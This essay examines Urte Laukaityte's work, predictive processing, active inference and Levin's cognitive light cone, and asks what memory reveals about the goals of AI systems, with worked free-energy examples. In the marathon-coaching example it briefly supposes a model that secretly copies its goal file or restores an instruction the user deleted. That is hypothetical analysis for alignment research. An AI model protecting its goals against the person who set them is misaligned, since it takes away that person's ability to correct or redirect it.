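# Urte Laukaityte, predictive processing and the goals of AI systems

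## Who is Urte Laukaityte, and what has she said about AI?

Urte Laukaityte (born in Vilnius in 1992) is a philosopher who works on psychiatry, cognitive science and the history of medicine. Most of her research concerns conditions in which a person's expectations seem to shape their symptoms, such as the placebo effect, hypnosis and mass hysteria. In the summer of 2023 she held a three-month research fellowship in AI safety to work on memory in artificial systems. The fellowship connects her with the debate about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Work on alignment requires some idea of what it is for a system to have a goal. Predictive processing and active inference, two theories that Laukaityte uses in her psychiatric work, offer one.

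Laukaityte has said very little in public about AI. The public material is the title and one-sentence description of her fellowship project, plus a few passing mentions of robots and artificial systems in her work on what counts as inference.

Laukaityte took a BA in linguistics at Cambridge and an MSc in cognitive science at Edinburgh. According to the Public Domain Review, where she is a contributing editor, she then completed a PhD in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. Around the start of 2025 she joined Aarhus University in Denmark as a postdoctoral fellow on "Rationality, Destigmatisation, and Mental Disorder", a project that Somogy Varga leads. Her author page at the magazine Aeon also lists this post.

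### Predictive processing and active inference

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. This largely reverses a simpler account of perception, in which signals travel inward from the eyes, ears and skin and the brain assembles them into an experience. The brain makes its predictions with a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes produce the signals that reach the senses. The prediction error is the difference between the input the brain predicted and the input that arrived. Small errors mostly pass unnoticed, while large ones change the model.

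Someone waiting for an important call might believe that their phone is in their pocket. When their trousers shift against their leg, the signal from the skin is faint and could have many causes. But the brain already predicts a buzz, and the signal fits that prediction fairly well, so the person feels the phone vibrate. Then they reach into the pocket and find it empty. The error is now large, and the brain changes its model to one in which the phone is on the kitchen table. Researchers call the expectations that a brain brings to a signal its priors. The fainter or more ambiguous the signal, the more the experience follows the prior.

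Active inference extends the theory to action. When prediction and input disagree, the brain can either revise the prediction or move the body to change the input. For example, if someone steps outside in a shirt on a January morning, the signals from their skin conflict with their brain's standing expectation of a warm body. Revising that expectation would be a poor solution, because a body that stays cold soon stops working. So the person goes back for a coat, which brings the input into line with the prediction.

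Smith, Badcock and Friston, in *Recent advances in the application of predictive coding and active inference models*, describe a brain that predicts the input it would receive under different courses of action and uses these predictions to select actions that keep the body within the narrow range of states it can survive. On this account, the person sees frost on the window and takes the coat before feeling any cold. The three write that neuroscience has "converged" on the view of the brain as a prediction machine. That is a generous description, and one of the three, Karl Friston, is the chief architect of active inference.

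Nothing in the coat example is called a desire. Expecting to be warm plays the role that wanting to be warm plays in an ordinary explanation. This is what has drawn people who think about the goals of AI systems to the theory.

### Symptoms and expectations

The same mechanism applies to signals from inside the body, which is the area Laukaityte works in. Aarhus University describes her doctoral work as an inferential account of symptom perception and says she regularly draws on predictive processing and active inference. Akademie Schloss Solitude, a German residency programme that hosted her from October 2022 to June 2023, similarly says that much of her thinking comes from research within that framework.

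An inferential account treats a symptom as something like a conclusion, whereas the older view treats it as a direct readout of damage. *Explaining symptoms in general practice*, a paper on consultations with family doctors, describes the predictive processing version of this account. In this version, a symptom is the brain's best estimate of the state of the body, based on evidence that includes nerve signals, earlier illnesses, expectations of recovery and even how relatives respond. Someone who has survived a heart attack may have a strong prior that links chest discomfort with danger, so a twinge another person would ignore becomes alarming. The patient need not be able to put this prior into words. *Beyond diagnosis in general practice* reserves the word "belief" for propositions a patient could articulate, because much of what shapes a symptom operates below that level.

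Some patients have weakness, tremor or numbness that no disease explains. In *A Bayesian account of 'hysteria'*, Edwards, Adams and colleagues attribute these "functional symptoms" to the balance between prior beliefs and sensory evidence. Attention to the body, expectations of symptoms, emotional experiences and beliefs about illness all shift that balance. A strong enough prior can then produce a symptom without an injury.

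Laukaityte's hypothesis of psychosomatic mental illness starts from bodily cases of this kind. She argues that people's subconscious beliefs about themselves probably generate psychogenic bodily symptoms. In *Psychosomatic Mental Illness*, she sees "no reason to restrict the content" of such beliefs to the body. If a belief about one's leg can make the leg weak, a belief about one's mind could perhaps produce a psychiatric symptom by the same mechanism. Her candidates are conditions that psychiatry has trouble explaining: culture-bound syndromes, which occur only in particular societies; transient mental illnesses, which appear in one period and then vanish; and mass hysteria.

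She also limits the claim by acknowledging that organic mental disorders exist and that a psychosomatic one would be no less severe or debilitating. A psychosomatic disorder might mimic an organic one, and she expects some patients to have both.

The argument depends mostly on the step from body to mind, which is supported only by the absence of a reason against it, and someone could still supply one. In the bodily case, a strong prior overrides weak or ambiguous signals from muscles, skin and gut. It is less clear what the corresponding signals would be for mood or memory. The hypothesis would also be hard to test in the clinic, because psychiatrists diagnose mainly by symptoms and would tend to give an illness that mimics another the same diagnosis. Computational psychiatry might eventually help. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes that field as an attempt to understand mental illness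 through differences in the underlying computation, and such differences could exist between two illnesses with the same symptoms.

Laukaityte (2024) also argues, in *Rehabilitating placebo*, an audio essay for the podcast Many Minds, that medicine has not yet made full use of the placebo effect. The effect produces measurable physiological changes, some of them clinically helpful, and she would like it to be used more, including "as a treatment in its own right" (quoted by the Templeton World Charity Foundation). Her sources include research on Parkinson's disease and allergies, and a study of rats given naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. If naloxone cancels a placebo's pain relief, that relief must have come at least partly from the body's own opioids.

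The essay also covers the limits of placebos and their harmful counterpart, nocebo, in which people who expect side effects get them. Laukaityte points to research on open-label placebos, which patients know are placebos. If those work well enough, they largely answer the objection that doctors have to lie to prescribe placebos. The evidence for prescribing them would then have to come from open-label trials, because results from trials in which patients did not know they were taking placebos may not carry over.

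The explicit link between Laukaityte's work and predictive processing comes from the Aarhus and Solitude profiles. The phrase doesn't appear in her summary of psychosomatic mental illness or in the published description and notes of the placebo essay, though this work could be read as applied predictive processing because expectations play such a large role in it.

### From delusions to artificial systems

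Psychiatrists commonly define a delusion as a belief that rests on incorrect inference, so what counts as a delusion depends on what counts as inference. *Delusion and Inference* (2024), a chapter Laukaityte co-wrote, proposes a minimal definition on which an inference needs neither propositional content nor conscious deliberation. The possible inferrers it considers range from "basal organisms and soft robots" to collective agents. The chapter draws on basal cognition, the study of memory, learning and goal pursuit in cells and other systems without brains. When the chapter came out, Laukaityte wrote on the social network Bluesky that if cognition goes "all the way down" when perception, learning and memory work properly, the same should hold when they go wrong. She called this idea "scale-free psychiatry", meaning that the concepts would apply to systems of every size.

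A second chapter, Colombo and Laukaityte's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), turned the definition into a general account, which the two summarised in a blog post that October. On their view, an inference is a transition from inputs and current representations to an output representation. It must be a transition that one can assess as more or less rational, and it must involve information that matters to the organism. Human reasoners make inferences in this sense, and unconscious parts of a mind and non-human organisms could too. Colombo and Laukaityte also include "potentially certain artificial systems", which is the closest Laukaityte comes in print to a position on the minds of machines.

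In the post, they answer three objections. One is that inference originally meant a conscious, rule-governed step in thought. They reply that Hermann von Helmholtz wrote of "unconscious conclusions" in perception as early as the nineteenth century. Critics may also say that the definition includes mere association, as when a smell calls up a memory. They reply that bare causal transitions and deliberate reasoning in language lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. Paul Bello was not persuaded. He commented under the post that deliberate reasoning seems more flexible and more abstract than unconscious processes, and that the capacities behind it may differ between species in jumps rather than gradually.

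The last objection is that the account conflates reasoning about what is true with reasoning about what to do. Laukaityte and Colombo accept this and consider it a strength. They say that inferences outside formal logic serve some adaptive goal, and that how rational an inference is depends on the inferrer's goals and its motivational or energetic state, as well as on factors like speed and frugality.

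In that reply, goals are a given part of the standard for judging an inference. Active inference, by contrast, is an attempt to derive goal-directed behaviour from inference. A reader could accept the whole definition and still have no view on whether inference explains what an AI system pursues.

The definition also does not settle which artificial systems qualify. Another commenter objected that machines calculate but do not evaluate, whereas hormones and feelings give every animal decision some value for the animal. This objection has some support in the definition, which refers to information that matters to an organism, since a language model has no metabolism to maintain. But something else might play the role of metabolism in a machine, and the word "potentially" in the definition allows for either answer.

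### The PIBBSS fellowship

Laukaityte did her one project on artificial systems themselves earlier, in 2023, at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). The organisation brings people who study intelligence in nature into research on AI risk, and its summer fellowship pairs them with mentors from AI alignment. Nora and Dusan, who organised the 2023 round, said they ran it because fields outside computer science have useful and perhaps critical things to contribute to AI safety, and because they knew of no other programme that offered people from those fields a way into the technical work.

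The 2023 round ran from mid-June to mid-September, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. A typical fellow was near the end of a PhD or a postdoctoral researcher. The fellows worked remotely for the first half, with reading groups on AI risk, and then shared an office in Prague. Each was to write three reports, at the start, middle and end, on the project's aim, its progress and how it might fail. The fellowship closed with an online symposium, scheduled for 19–22 September (PIBBSS, 2023), that drew about 170 visitors.

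One fellow used research on army ants to look for unexpected abilities in groups of language models, another asked whether a mechanism behind human self-deception could arise in AI systems, and a third wrote on tort law. One anonymous fellow told Nora and Dusan that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of artificial networks, and that some might not translate into anything useful.

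Laukaityte's project was titled *(Scale-Free) Memory and the Cognitive Light Cone of Artificial Systems*. In their one-sentence description, Nora and Dusan say the project explored what memory contributes to the "forward-facing capacities" of artificial systems, using an idea from basal cognition called the cognitive light cone. This is the biologist Michael Levin's term for the extent in space and time of the goals a system can pursue. Neither the title nor the description mentions predictive processing or active inference.

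She probably wrote the project up, since the organisers marked one other fellow on their list as having submitted no written work, but not her. However, no write-up has been found, nor any recording of a symposium talk, and a search for later talks and texts found no published argument by her about active inference and the goals of AI systems.

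## What can a system's memory reveal about the reach of its goals?

On 12 September 2023, Laukaityte was on the programme of a Munich workshop about unusual kinds of memory. Her joint talk with Aliya Dewey of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg was titled "(Basal) memory as sensitivity to backward-facing concerns", and its long abstract appears on the page of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *The Unconventional Memory Workshop* (2023). Her PIBBSS symposium talk was scheduled for a week later, and PIBBSS listed its title as "TBD". The Munich abstract doesn't mention the PIBBSS fellowship, so it can't be treated as a report on her project, but it is the fullest argument about memory and AI that carries Laukaityte's name.

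The talk and the project seem to cover two parts of the same subject. By Nora and Dusan's description, the project was about what memory does for a system's "forward-facing" capacities, while the talk was about what memory is. Both start from Michael Levin's cognitive light cone.

### Levin's light cone

In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could have influenced it and everything it could influence, given that nothing travels faster than light. Levin (2019) applied this idea to minds in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*. A system's cognitive light cone, in his account, extends to the most distant events that the system "can measure and attempts to regulate". His diagrams place the system in the middle, with space running sideways and time running upwards, so the part of the cone below the system represents memory and the part above represents anticipation.

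"Goal" here has a minimal meaning taken from control engineering. A system has a goal if it compares the current state with a set point, acts to close the gap, and compares again. A thermostat can do this without being aware of what it is doing.

A bacterium's cone covers little more than the sugar concentration around it. The human cone is far larger. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) note that people store sugar to bake a cake later, and that some work to stabilise food prices over the next century, which is longer than they will live. Dogs fall in between. Levin says they have a good memory but very little foresight, since nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks.

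Levin's cognitive light cone measures the size of a system's goals, which *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) explicitly distinguishes from how far the system can sense. A telescope that records light from a distant galaxy has no goals there. Similarly, a language model's ability to describe the fall of Rome does not show that its goals extend that far into the past.

Levin calls the scheme "semi-quantitative", which is fair, because the shapes he draws for ticks, dogs and people are informed guesses. One task he leaves for later is to fill in the diagrams with behavioural data from real organisms and AI agents.

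Levin also wants the description to be scale-free, so that it fits cells, tissues, animals and groups equally well. His best example is the axolotl, a salamander that regrows a lost limb and stops when the limb is complete. No single cell stores the length of a leg. Each cell has small set points for things like metabolism, but cells that exchange electrical signals can together hold a much larger one and work towards it. Levin interprets cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours and falls back on the goals of a single cell. The time span of its goals shrinks from the decades over which a body is maintained to perhaps a year, by which time the cell may have killed its host.

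Some experiments support this. Researchers made healthy pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like a spreading cancer by changing the voltage of one population of cells. Others used the opposite voltage change to stop human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signalling matters in cancer, but weaker evidence for the light cone, because a biologist could accept all of them without ever describing cells as having goals. Levin's test for a metaphor is whether it leads to better prediction and control than its rivals, and nobody has run that test for AI systems.

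### Why looking ahead takes memory

A swimming bacterium finds food by comparing the sugar level now with the level a moment ago, and it carries on if the level is rising. A single reading wouldn't show which way to go. Levin treats the short delay between sensing and responding as a very early form of memory, and as the point where reacting to the world starts to become anticipating it. Slime moulds can learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward, and they store that lesson as salt absorbed into their bodies.

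A system needs this kind of memory to supply the regularities it predicts from. To pursue a goal over time, it also needs a record of the goal. To regrow a leg, the axolotl's cells need some specification of the leg that survives its loss. Researchers have rewritten such a specification in flatworms by altering the animals' electrical state without changing their genes, which produced permanently two-headed worms.

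There is a decent case that long-range goals need some lasting record, but a system can have a lasting record without long-range goals. Levin's dog, for example, has a long memory but makes only short plans. Pezzulo and Levin accept more generally that the dimensions of a cone are related but "do not necessarily co-vary". They mention the honey bee, which navigates over large distances but has little depth in time.

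Another example comes from Deepa Rajan, who spoke in the same session of the Munich workshop as Dewey and Laukaityte. Rajan studies *Stentor*, a giant single-celled organism that contracts when knocked and gradually learns to ignore repeated knocks. After an hour of training it forgets within 15 minutes, but after a night of training it can remember for hours. It would be odd to conclude that the longer training also gives it goals that extend hours into the future.

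### Memory as concern

Dewey and Laukaityte deal with such cases by changing what counts as memory. One of the two approaches they consider is to take an ordinary account of memory, work out what a system remembers, and define the backward part of its cone as the remembered events it also cares about. They reject this because the cone is a tool for comparing very different kinds of agent and asking what each kind can remember at all, and an account designed for human recollection may not suit slime moulds.

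Their alternative starts from the cone and identifies memory with its backward part, or "the set of past representations that are relevant to the cognitive agent's concerns". They admit this sounds strange, because memories and concerns relate to the world in opposite ways. If someone remembers that a shop opens on Sundays and it doesn't, the memory is wrong. If they merely want it to open on Sundays, the want isn't wrong, and the shop would have to change for the two to match. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

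Dewey and Laukaityte reply that something similar is already true of episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. They suggest that we group these memories together because the events made a difference to our own experience, and conscious beings are especially concerned with their own experience. Their account keeps the link to concern but drops the restriction to conscious experience, so a creature without consciousness can have memory too.

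The comparison is clever, but it stretches the word "concern". People remember the carpet in a dentist's waiting room without caring about it in any usual sense. If experiencing the carpet makes it a concern, then nearly everything is a concern. According to the abstract, the talk would elaborate on the notion, and the account would depend mostly on that elaboration.

On Dewey and Laukaityte's definition, a system without concerns has no memory. An archive that holds centuries of records but pursues nothing is therefore not a counterexample to a tie between memory and goals. But the definition also makes it harder to learn about goals from memory. One must already know what a system is concerned with to tell which of its stored records are memory, so the memory can't serve as independent evidence of those concerns. If memory means storage, as it ordinarily does, one can measure it first,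 but the dog and *Stentor* show that the result settles little about the system's goals.

What a system chooses to keep might be more promising evidence. An agent with room for only a hundred notes has to discard most of what it comes across, so the notes it keeps would give some indication of what guides its behaviour. But the user may have told it what to keep.

### The same model with and without notes

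Suppose a woman asks a language model in November to help her prepare for a marathon in April. She mentions that she hurt her knee last year by adding distance too quickly. The model's only memory is its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This is enough while the conversation lasts. The model draws up a plan, and when she proposes doubling her Sunday run, it advises against this because her mention of the injury is still in the context window.

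In January she opens a new conversation and asks whether she can run 30 kilometres on Sunday. The model no longer has any information about her knee or her training plan. It may still give sensible general advice, because its knowledge of running and injuries is in its weights, the numbers set during its training. But its advice can't take into account that she is three weeks ahead of schedule, because it doesn't have the plan.

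With a file that it can write to at the end of each session and reread at the start of the next, the same model can keep track of her training without any change to its weights. In January it reads her plan, the notes on her knee and last week's total, and recommends 22 kilometres. It can measure her progress against a target from two months earlier, adjust for a week lost to flu, and remind her in February to replace her shoes. In Levin's thin sense of the word, there is now a goal that lasts five months, since something compares her running with a set point and acts on the difference.

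The system still does nothing between sessions. If she stops opening the app in February, no part of the system keeps working towards April, whereas the axolotl's cells work without anyone prompting them. A developer could reduce this difference too by adding a timer that starts the model every morning.

Real memory systems fall short of the ideal file in other ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the usual design as a limited context window coupled to a large external store, from which most systems retrieve old text word for word by its similarity to the current query. This record is more faithful than human memory, which reconstructs the past each time and distorts it in the process. But when asked about hills on Sunday, the system may fail to retrieve a note about a knee because the question and the note aren't similar enough.

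Even a note that the system retrieves may have little effect on its behaviour. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) links keeping commitments to memory that is bound to some lasting structure of the self, much as people's autobiographical memories support their current goals. Current agents tend to lack such a structure across long sessions. In the example, the file might contain the line "do not let her add more than ten per cent a week", and the model might read it and still give in when she pleads.

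It is less obvious whose goal the marathon is. The woman supplied it, and if she replaced the line in the file with "learn to swim", the model would coach her in swimming. But being able to rewrite a goal doesn't settle whose it is. Researchers overwrote the two-headed flatworms' set point too, and nobody infers that a flatworm's body plan belongs to the researchers. For alignment, how a system treats the record may matter more than who owns the goal. A model that follows whatever the file contains is easy to redirect, but one that made hidden copies of the file, or restored the old line after the woman deleted it, would be protecting a goal against the person who set it.

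Taking away a system's notes makes it harder for the system to follow up on what it has started, but does not guarantee that its goals are short-term either. If training had left a model with a slight tendency to favour some outcome, the tendency would be present in every new conversation, because the weights are the same in each. The model could act on it a million times without remembering that it had done so before. Similarly, a young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter.

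### Long tasks and wide cones

Dewey and Laukaityte write in their abstract that, assuming basal cognition research is broadly correct, nobody is likely to build a superintelligence whose light cone is as small as that of a tick, an animal that senses and acts only right next to its body. They call such a system "extremely improbable". But they thought the AI techniques of the time were not geared towards widening the cone significantly.

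METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

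A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a human would need, though the model may take far fewer. It doesn't measure the upper half of a light cone, which is how far into the future a system's goals reach. The task description supplies the goal. A model that finishes a long piece of software has planned well enough to keep many steps in order, but it need not have any goal for the software after the task ends, just as a contractor can spend three days on a roof without having a view on how the house should look in ten years.

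The figures raise a problem for the tick argument. If completing long tasks is enough for a wide cone, current techniques have widened it a great deal since 2023. If only a system's own lasting concerns count, these models' cones may still be small, but a system with a small cone can then be far more able than the argument suggests. Dewey and Laukaityte could answer that finishing a 27-hour task is far from superintelligence, and that the narrow cone will limit systems later. That may be so, but the abstract gives no reason to expect the limit at any particular point.

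In 2019, Levin made a related guess that significant general AI might be impossible until machines are, "at their core, homeostatic goal-seeking systems". Such systems are built around keeping themselves within certain bounds, as living things are. His guess looks less likely to be right now than it did then.

### Where artificial systems fit

Levin describes his rubric as independent of what a system is made of, so in principle anyone can draw a cone for a machine. Other definitions in the same field are harder for a machine to meet. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) quotes one from Pamela Lyon, in which cognition serves an organism's "existential needs", such as survival and reproduction. A language model has no such needs in any straightforward sense, so it would not meet Lyon's definition even if its cone turned out to be large.

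In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), including Levin, place systems on three maps instead of offering a definition. Cells, slime moulds and lab-grown organoids go on the basal map, and artificial agents share the neural map with animals that have brains. Language models appear on the third map, for hybrids of humans and AI, which treats a model and its user as one system in which each learns from the other. Positions on the basal map are only relative, so they don't measure how much cognition a system has.

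The hybrid map suits the marathon example rather well. The woman supplies the goal and does the running, the file stores the plan from one month to the next, and the model does the comparing. Without any one of them, the five-month goal would not last. Solé and colleagues describe a slime mould in a maze similarly. The mould ends up with short, efficient paths between food sources, but it doesn't compute them by itself, because the experimenter's walls rule out most of the alternatives. If long-range goals in AI systems mostly arise in this way, an inventory of the model's memory will miss part of what sustains them, and one would also have to examine the files, the timers and the people.

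Groups of AI agents would be a good place to test the "scale-free" part of Laukaityte's title. Levin notes that a trained slime mould can pass on what it has learned by fusing with an untrained one, after which both have access to the same memory. Agents that read and write a common file similarly share a memory, and the file could let a project continue after every agent that started it has shut down. Researchers could investigate experimentally whether the group then has a goal that none of its members has, for instance by damaging the work and seeing whether the agents repair it without new instructions.

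## How do predictive processing and active inference describe goals?

Active inference keeps the comparison central to Levin's minimal definition of a goal but replaces the set point with a probability distribution called the prior preference. The prior preference assigns a probability to every outcome the agent might observe, and the agent acts to bring about outcomes with high probabilities. An agent that wants a warm room is one whose prior preference assigns a very high probability to the room being warm.

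Describing wanting as a kind of expecting is odd, since people often want things they don't expect to get. Philosophers disagree about whether a prior preference is a belief, a desire or something else, and much of the disagreement depends on the preference's role in the mathematics.

### Two kinds of free energy

The Alignment Forum's *predictive processing* page gives the division of labour in active inference: perception minimises variational free energy, and action minimises expected free energy. Variational free energy measures how badly the agent's current estimate of the world accounts for what it has just observed:

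F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world that produced it. The agent's current estimate of that state is q(s), which assigns a probability to each possibility. The estimate it would reach by applying Bayes' rule exactly to its generative model is p(s|o). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o), and is zero only if they are identical. The probability of the observation under the generative model is p(o), and its negative natural logarithm, −ln p(o), is the surprise. KL can't be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

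Suppose a delivery robot is trying to work out whether anyone is home. It starts with even odds, and in its model the lights are on in 80 per cent of occupied houses and 20 per cent of empty ones. The robot sees that the lights are on, which had a probability of 0.5 under the model, so the surprise is 0.693. Until the robot updates, its estimate is still 50 per cent, while Bayes' rule gives 80. The divergence between the two is 0.223, and adding this to the surprise gives an F of 0.916. When the robot moves its estimate to 80 per cent, the divergence disappears and F falls to 0.693. Changing the estimate again cannot reduce F further, so the robot would have to change its model or act to get less surprising observations.

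Calculating p(s|o) in a realistic model usually takes too much computation. But one can rearrange F so that it contains only the agent's estimate and the generative model, so F can be computed in place of surprise.

To choose an action, the agent needs a score for observations it hasn't made yet. It calculates the expected free energy of each policy:

G = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The policy is π, and q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows that policy. Here p(o) stands for the prior preference, whereas in F it stood for what the model predicts. The KL term, called risk, measures how far the observations the agent expects from the policy are from the ones it prefers. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, so H(p(o|s)) measures how unpredictable observations are in state s. E takes the average over the states the agent expects to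 reach. The second term, called ambiguity, penalizes policies that lead to situations where observations reveal little about the state of the world. Some versions also lower a policy's score by the amount the agent expects to learn about how its environment works.

### Choosing how to deliver a parcel

Suppose the robot will see for certain whether its parcel has arrived. Ambiguity is then zero, so G equals the risk. The robot's prior preference is 0.9 for "delivered" and 0.1 for "not delivered", and it has three policies to choose from.

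| Policy | Chance of delivery | G if the preference for delivery is 0.9 | G if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.044 | 1.363 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

For policy A the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044. Lower is better, so A is preferred even to C, which never fails. This is because the robot is trying to match a distribution in which one parcel in ten goes missing, rather than maximise deliveries, and by this measure a policy that loses two in ten is closer to that distribution than a policy that loses none.

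A and C have similar scores. Agents of this kind usually turn scores into probabilities, with each policy's probability proportional to e to the power of −G. With no further adjustment, that gives A 39 per cent, C 37 and B 24. Raising the preference for delivery to 0.99 puts C ahead of A, with scores of 0.010 and 0.429 respectively, and makes the robot behave much more like an ordinary maximiser.

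Reversing the preference to 0.1 for delivery raises A's score to 1.363 and leaves B's at 0.511, so B beats A, and C becomes the worst of the three. The formula works just as well for a robot that prefers lost parcels, because it describes how a goal guides choice and leaves open which goal the agent has. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that someone generally has to specify the preference in advance, because these agents mostly can't learn what they should do.

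### Belief and desire

Many philosophers agree with David Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge gets up to fetch one only if they also want one. A theory in which the brain only predicts seems to leave out desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that one version of predictive processing does leave it out but another does not, and that people on both sides of the debate have conflated the two.

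In the "optimistic" version, an agent acts because it predicts good outcomes and holds on to those predictions. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would get if the arm were already up, and reflexes move the arm until the signals match. The person who goes back for a coat in January also fits this version. A prediction works like a desire if it has enough precision, the theory's term for the confidence that makes it resist contrary evidence.

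People also change their minds about what to pursue, which is hard to explain if goals are predictions. Junker and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a brain predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". That prediction has to persist through an afternoon of thirst without water, or the brain would conclude that it belongs to someone who doesn't drink. But it has to change at once when the person learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but then it would need exceptions for every other situation too. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person can stop wanting the water without changing their other beliefs.

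The preference version, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, uses expected free energy. Its standard models represent an agent's preferred outcomes separately from what it has learned about its environment. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue will learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent's preferences amount to desires, since they guide its choices and don't change when its beliefs do.

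Some proponents disagree. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes an agent's preference as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term for a probability distribution, and that whether a distribution acts as a belief or a desire depends on how the rest of the system uses it. This seems right. If half the robot's parcels go missing, it should revise its forecast for the policy it has been following, but its preference stays at 0.9.

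The distinction can disappear again if an agent learns its preferences the same way it learns facts. Sajid and colleagues built such an agent in 2021, and it came to prefer whatever it observed most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who orders at random, notices a slight excess of spaghetti, and eats spaghetti for the rest of their life. They think the theory can't both explain everything with one kind of mental state and explain how people learn what is worth having.

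### Why not sit in a dark room?

If brains exist to minimise prediction error, people and animals could apparently do this by finding a dark, silent room and predicting darkness, but they don't live that way.

On the optimistic version, a person in the room still gets hungry. The brain keeps expecting a full stomach, so the error grows with hunger, and the person can remove it only by leaving to eat. On the preference version, the agent gives staying a low score because it forecasts hunger and prefers being fed. It may also have something to learn in the rest of the house.

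The reply works, but it depends mostly on the expectation of food. An agent with a strong prior preference for darkness would stay in the room, and so might a robot that never gets hungry and has nothing left to learn. The dark room example therefore shows that minimising error doesn't supply a goal by itself, though it doesn't refute active inference. Torresan and colleagues likewise say that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimising free energy alone.

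### Agents with an intended end state

In 2022, researchers reported that neurons grown in a dish had learned to play short rallies of the video game Pong. When the neurons missed the ball, the researchers sent them unpredictable noise. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) simulated this experiment in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, using an agent that had no reward and started with no information that it controlled the paddle.

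On a board of 5 by 6 squares, the agent learned that missing the ball led to noise. Because noise is ambiguous, moves that led to it had a high G, so the agent began to choose moves that hit the ball. It missed until about step 150 of 512, then managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider and lower board, its rallies never exceeded four hits, because it had to start moving the paddle earlier than its short planning horizon allowed.

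Friston and colleagues then gave an agent intended states, in this case those in which the paddle hits the ball. This agent plans backwards, marking every state from which one move leads to an intended state, then every state from which one move leads to a marked state, and so on until it reaches its current position. It then rules out moves that would prevent it from reaching the goal in time. On the harder board, it had rallies of four to six after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

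The difference was larger in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves four balls between three pillars to reach a target arrangement. The agent with an intended state solved all 100 problems, while the other solved only those that needed four moves or fewer. Both looked only one move ahead when scoring policies. An agent's goal can therefore lie much further ahead than its planning horizon, so the horizon is not a good measure of the agent's cognitive light cone.

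Friston and colleagues call the backward-planning agent's behaviour "intentional" and the other agent's merely "sentient", meaning that the latter plans using the consequences of its actions. These labels are a little misleading for the puzzle, because the weaker agent also had a prior preference for the target arrangement, but could only move towards arrangements that looked similar to it. The experiment therefore mainly compares two ways of pursuing a goal, rather than the presence and absence of a goal.

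In a third task, the agent had to cross a maze while avoiding black squares. When it had a mild preference for white squares over black, at odds of roughly 3 to 1, it took a shortcut over a black square. When the odds were about 55 to 1, it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

### Could reinforcement learning explain this?

Friston and colleagues say they show that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. They argue that nobody knows what a culture of neurons in a dish finds rewarding, so nobody can reward it.

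The noise has to be something other than a punishment, and it isn't obvious that it is. A reinforcement learning researcher could model unpredictable input as a negative reward and would also expect the neurons to avoid misses. The simulations don't settle this either, because they compare active inference agents only with one another. In the harder Pong game, the researchers chose hits as the intended states, and a programmer could assign a reward to the same states. Planning backwards from a goal is also an old technique from dynamic programming, which much of reinforcement learning is based on.

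Model-free reinforcement learning learns the value of actions without a model of what they lead to. The narrower claim that it poorly describes an agent that plans still holds. The agent on the easy board also learned to play without anyone marking an outcome as good.

Torresan and colleagues think the two approaches have more in common than their proponents often say. They write that specifying a prior preference "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that, in tasks of fixed length, a recursive form of planning with expected free energy maximises reward when the prior preference makes an outcome's probability grow exponentially with its reward. *Active inference and the two-step task* adds that without the incentive to gain information, an active inference agent can behave much like a pure reward maximiser, especially on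 simple tasks. Some difference remains in the parcel robot example, where a reward maximiser would choose C.

### Hard goals, soft goals and stepping stones

How a designer writes down a preference can matter as much as the outcome it favours. Torresan and colleagues tested this with agents that had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their moves did. They had four moves to plan, which gave 256 possible policies, six of which reached the goal.

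A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it out, with more on squares nearer the target. Some agents also had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a path of intermediate goals. This made four kinds of agent, and the researchers trained ten of each kind for 200 episodes.

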